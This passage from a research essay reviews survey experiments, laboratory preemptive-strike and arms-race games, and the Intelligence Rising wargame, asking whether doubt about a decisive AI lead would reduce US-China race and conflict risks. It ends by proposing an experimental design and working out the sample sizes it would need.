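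The nationalist message said that America should invest much more to stay ahead. It quoted a leaked memo from a National Security Council official, who wrote that China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" had put the country on "a path to getting there first". The second message warned that a race could cause catastrophic accidents, and quoted Elon Musk on the danger of a third world war. The third repeated the warning about accidents but ended with Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be a disaster or could be created "for the good of the world".

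The Center for the Governance of AI then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The percentages in the table come from the Center's *Appendix B*. The averages can be calculated from them by assigning the overall mean to people who answered "don't know", as the Center did.

| Message | Agreed | Disagreed | Average (−2 to +2) |
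|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 0.61 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 |
| War risks (Musk) | 46% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Common humanity (Hawking) | 50% | 13% | 0.60 |

In its chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center reports that the war-risks message reduced agreement by 27 per cent and that the other two messages had little effect. The 27 per cent is the fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45, as a percentage of the control group's average. The share of people who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by about 6.

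Even this small effect may not be reliable. The Musk and Hawking messages began with the same paragraph about accidents, yet only the Musk message reduced support. Perhaps the mention of a world war made the difference, or perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning. The result could also be due to chance, because three messages and two policy questions gave six effects to test. Even if no message had any effect, at least one of six independent tests would pass the usual threshold for significance about one time in four.

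The nationalist message is more relevant to belief in a decisive lead because it said that China might get there first. It didn't raise support for military AI, and average support was slightly lower than in the control group. But the message didn't say what would happen to the country that came second. Everyone in the study, including the control group, had also just read about an arms race, so people inclined to be alarmed by one may already have been alarmed.

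Many people supported both more military AI and more cooperation with China, and support for one was almost uncorrelated with support for the other (−0.05). The Center concluded that anyone campaigning against an arms race would have to explain that military investment can make cooperation less likely. This illustrates the security dilemma, since people who favour both policies may not expect more military AI to frighten China.

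More recent work suggests that fear of AI doesn't reliably make people want less of it in their own military. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses, which the researchers hadn't expected. One possible reason is that they don't want their enemies to be the only ones with AI. The result is only a correlation, though, and these people may simply take AI more seriously in general.

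### Does seeing the other side's fear help?

John Herz hoped that rivals could escape the security dilemma if each came to see the other's hostility as defensive. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested a similar idea with a survey experiment in China and the United States. They found thinking consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other country's perspective changed the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation.

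An American who imagines being a Chinese official may realize that the official is frightened. The American may then conclude that the United States should reassure him, or that it should buy more weapons because frightened people arm themselves. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, likewise cautions that perspective-taking can amplify conflict between the two countries.

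*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) comes closer to testing whether doubt about a technology would calm people. Bell and Quek ran matching experiments in China and the United States in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. Some respondents had to consider a factor that theorists expect to ease the dilemma: nuclear weapons, economic interdependence, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the fact that each side's actions frighten the other. None of these easily reduced their sense of threat.

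Two of those factors come from Jervis's theory. Even if thinking about nuclear deterrence doesn't make people feel safer, learning that AI can't overcome it might. Most adults already know that their country has nuclear weapons, and whatever comfort they take from this was presumably there before the experiment began. A Chinese official would learn something new from a credible report that China's submarines could survive a superintelligent adversary. The results therefore give reason to doubt that general reassurance will work, but less reason to doubt specific technical evidence of the kind Soviet scientists gave Gorbachev.

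### Striking first out of fear

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game designed to test whether people would attack a stranger just because the stranger could attack them. Players of this preemptive strike game risk real money, whereas survey respondents lose nothing by giving a belligerent answer.

Two players who can't communicate each start with 1,500 yen and have 60 seconds in which they may press a button. If neither presses, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer strike back. Nobody can make money by attacking, so the only material reason to press is to avoid losing 1,000 yen if the other player presses first.

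Almost half the players pressed the button. In another version, only one of the two players had a button, and just 1 of 26 used it. This is strong evidence that most of the attackers acted out of fear rather than spite, because a spiteful player would have attacked a defenceless opponent too. It also demonstrates Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and a smaller penalty for being struck. Both studies also sorted players into two groups. Players attacked members of their own group about as often as outsiders, even though the students in the later study identified with their own group.

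| | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen |
| Cost of striking | 100 yen | 100 yen |
| Loss from being struck | 1,000 yen | 500 yen |
| Expected chance of attack above which striking pays | 18% | 33% |
| Share who struck their own group | 29% | 19% |
| Share who struck the other group | 32% | 19% |

The fourth row follows from the payoffs, if two players who both strike are equally likely to be first. In the 2013 game, holding back leaves a player 100 yen better off than striking if the opponent is peaceful, but 450 yen worse off on average if the opponent attacks. Striking therefore gives the higher average payoff when the chance of attack is above 100/550, or about 18 per cent. With the smaller penalty, the threshold rises to 100/300, or about 33 per cent.

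In the 2013 game, about 30 per cent of players struck. Players' fear of one another was therefore justified, and those who struck out of fear gained about 65 yen on average compared with holding back. In 2017, only 19 per cent struck, well below the 33 per cent needed to make striking worthwhile in that game, and strikers lost about 40 yen on average.

This seems to support the idea that doubt would calm a crisis. Halving the damage made striking first less attractive, and the share of players who struck fell by more than a third. But the two studies had different participants, starting sums and time limits, so the reduced damage may not be the only cause. And roughly one player in five was still afraid enough to pay to attack a stranger who probably wasn't going to attack.

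The victim cannot retaliate in either version, so both are closer to a contest in which one side can gain a decisive lead than to one between countries with secure second-strike forces.

Nir Halevy later used the game to study which emotions lie behind these attacks. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he teaches, the strikes had more to do with a lack of hope than with fear. People struck more when he raised the risk of being attacked. If he is right about hope, people need both a reason to expect the other side to hold back and a smaller loss if it doesn't. A government in the RAND race model also needs both.

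Peter Gries's *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict* gave the game a political setting. In the first study, 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese college students played against one another. In a second study, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews before playing, in which experts described economic ties between the United States and China more positively or more negatively. The positive interviews reduced attacks on Chinese players but not on Japanese ones. The negative interviews made the Americans angrier about China's rise, and they attacked Chinese players more.

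This seems to conflict with Bell and Quek, who found that thinking about interdependence did little to reduce the sense of threat. The Gries sample is small, so the difference could be due to chance. But the two studies also measured different things. People may still see China as a threat but become less willing to pay for a preemptive strike against it, and that willingness matters more for preventing wars than the sense of threat does.

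### Lab versions of a decisive lead

In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021), two players earn money over several rounds and can spend some of it on weapons, which they have to build before they can use them. Whoever has more weapons can pay to strike, which destroys almost all of the victim's ability to earn and leaves the victim unable to strike. The rules therefore give the better-armed player a decisive lead.

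Even so, players didn't always exploit it. A balance of power was effective in keeping the peace, as one would expect when only the better-armed player can strike. More surprisingly, weapons deterred attacks better when players couldn't see each other's stockpiles, presumably because they couldn't be sure who was ahead.

That result is a problem for Kreps's proposal that countries publish their progress in AI to reduce the danger of miscalculation, because not knowing who could carry out a successful strike made players in this game more careful. But the game is only limited evidence about a real AI race, because its players knew exactly what a successful strike would do. Leaders in an AI race would be unsure about that as well as about who could carry one out.

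Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) also studied preventive war in the laboratory. In their experiment, a rising player offers a division of the money, and a declining player accepts it or fights. Then the odds of winning a fight shift towards the rising player, and the two players bargain again. This is very close to Powell's model, so the experiment tests whether real people behave roughly as the model predicts.

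Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding promise. They also fought fewer when they could talk to each other or met repeatedly. When fighting was expensive and the rising player's first offer was generous enough, preventive wars almost disappeared.

Of the experiments here, this one is the most directly relevant to doubt about a decisive AI advantage. A government that comes to expect AI to shift power modestly rather than overwhelmingly is moving from the dangerous version of this game to the safer one. But the experimenters told the players how large the shift would be, while leaders facing a rival's AI project would be arguing about its size. The experiment therefore can't show how people behave when they are unsure.

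### The Intelligence Rising game

Wargames are less precise than laboratory experiments but look more like real politics. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. An independent interviewer questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

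Races in the game often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players sometimes fought earlier too, mostly over Taiwan. Cyberattacks were widespread, and theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events in all the games. Companies told governments they cared about safety but often neglected it in private.

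Players did agree to slow down, but usually only after a government had taken over the companies or partnered with them. Even then, players found it hard to trust each other and often cheated. Cutting off the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.

These players were much readier to use force than Burdette and Demelash expect real governments to be, possibly because nobody dies in a tabletop exercise and it ends within a day. The games are therefore a poor guide to the probability of war, but the sequence of events is plausible and matches the one Katzke and Futerman predict.

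Much of what the game seems to reveal is also built into its design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that it deals specifically with race-like conditions and that all the teams seek to develop "radically transformative AI", so players didn't have to decide whether there was a race or whether the prize was large. One of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may also have encouraged players to expect a dramatic ending. When a losing team attacked, its members may have been acting on a belief about AI they already held, or just on their understanding of what sort of game they were in.

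Players raced hard to be first, and sometimes fought over it, but teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time. This doesn't fit the idea that the first to finish wins everything, and the facilitators call it "winners take all rather than winner takes all".

Running the game also made the facilitators much more worried about a race leading to war between states. They grew more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states, and came to see guarantees of autonomy on both sides as critical to a good outcome. Such guarantees, like a promise to share the winner's gains, would shrink the prize gap but face the commitment problem, as the frequent cheating in the game suggests.

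### From students to cabinets

Most of the people in these studies were students or members of the public, not the handful of officials who would decide whether to race or strike. This is only a limited problem. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer analysed 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from the makeup of the two groups rather than from the elites' expertise.

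Officials also decide in groups, which may not correct their members' mistakes. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that make people hawkish. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), another group experiment, Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and then changed it less in response to new information. If the same is true of beliefs about AI, reassuring evidence would do more good before a cabinet has made up its mind than afterwards. But the experiment was about resolve, and committees may treat technical forecasts differently.

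These methods have nearly opposite weaknesses. Polls describe what people think about the real AI race but can't show what would change their views. Survey experiments can show that a message changed an answer, but respondents have nothing at stake when they answer. Laboratory games pay people according to their choices and let researchers isolate causes, but they remove almost everything that makes AI confusing. Wargames bring the confusion back, but without a comparison group, researchers can't tell which part of it made the players fight.

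A direct test wouldn't be very hard to design. Participants would all read the same briefing about a rival's AI project, except for one paragraph. Half would read that the country in second place would lose its nuclear deterrent and never catch up, and the other half would read that its submarines would survive and that it could copy the technology within a year. The researchers would first check that the paragraph had changed participants' beliefs, then ask them to choose between speeding up, seeking an agreement and sabotaging the rival. A second paragraph could say whether the rival's leaders thought the lead was decisive, since the formal models suggest that this matters as much as one's own opinion.

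That makes four groups. The researchers would need about 385 people in each, or roughly 1,540 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in racing from 50 to 40 per cent between any two of them. Recruiting that many people is easy among the public but very difficult among officials. With 50 officials in each group, the smallest fall they could reliably detect would be about 26 percentage points. A cheaper alternative would be to run a game like *Intelligence Rising* many times under two sets of rules and count how often the losers attack. The first team to finish could disarm the others under one set of rules but not under the other.
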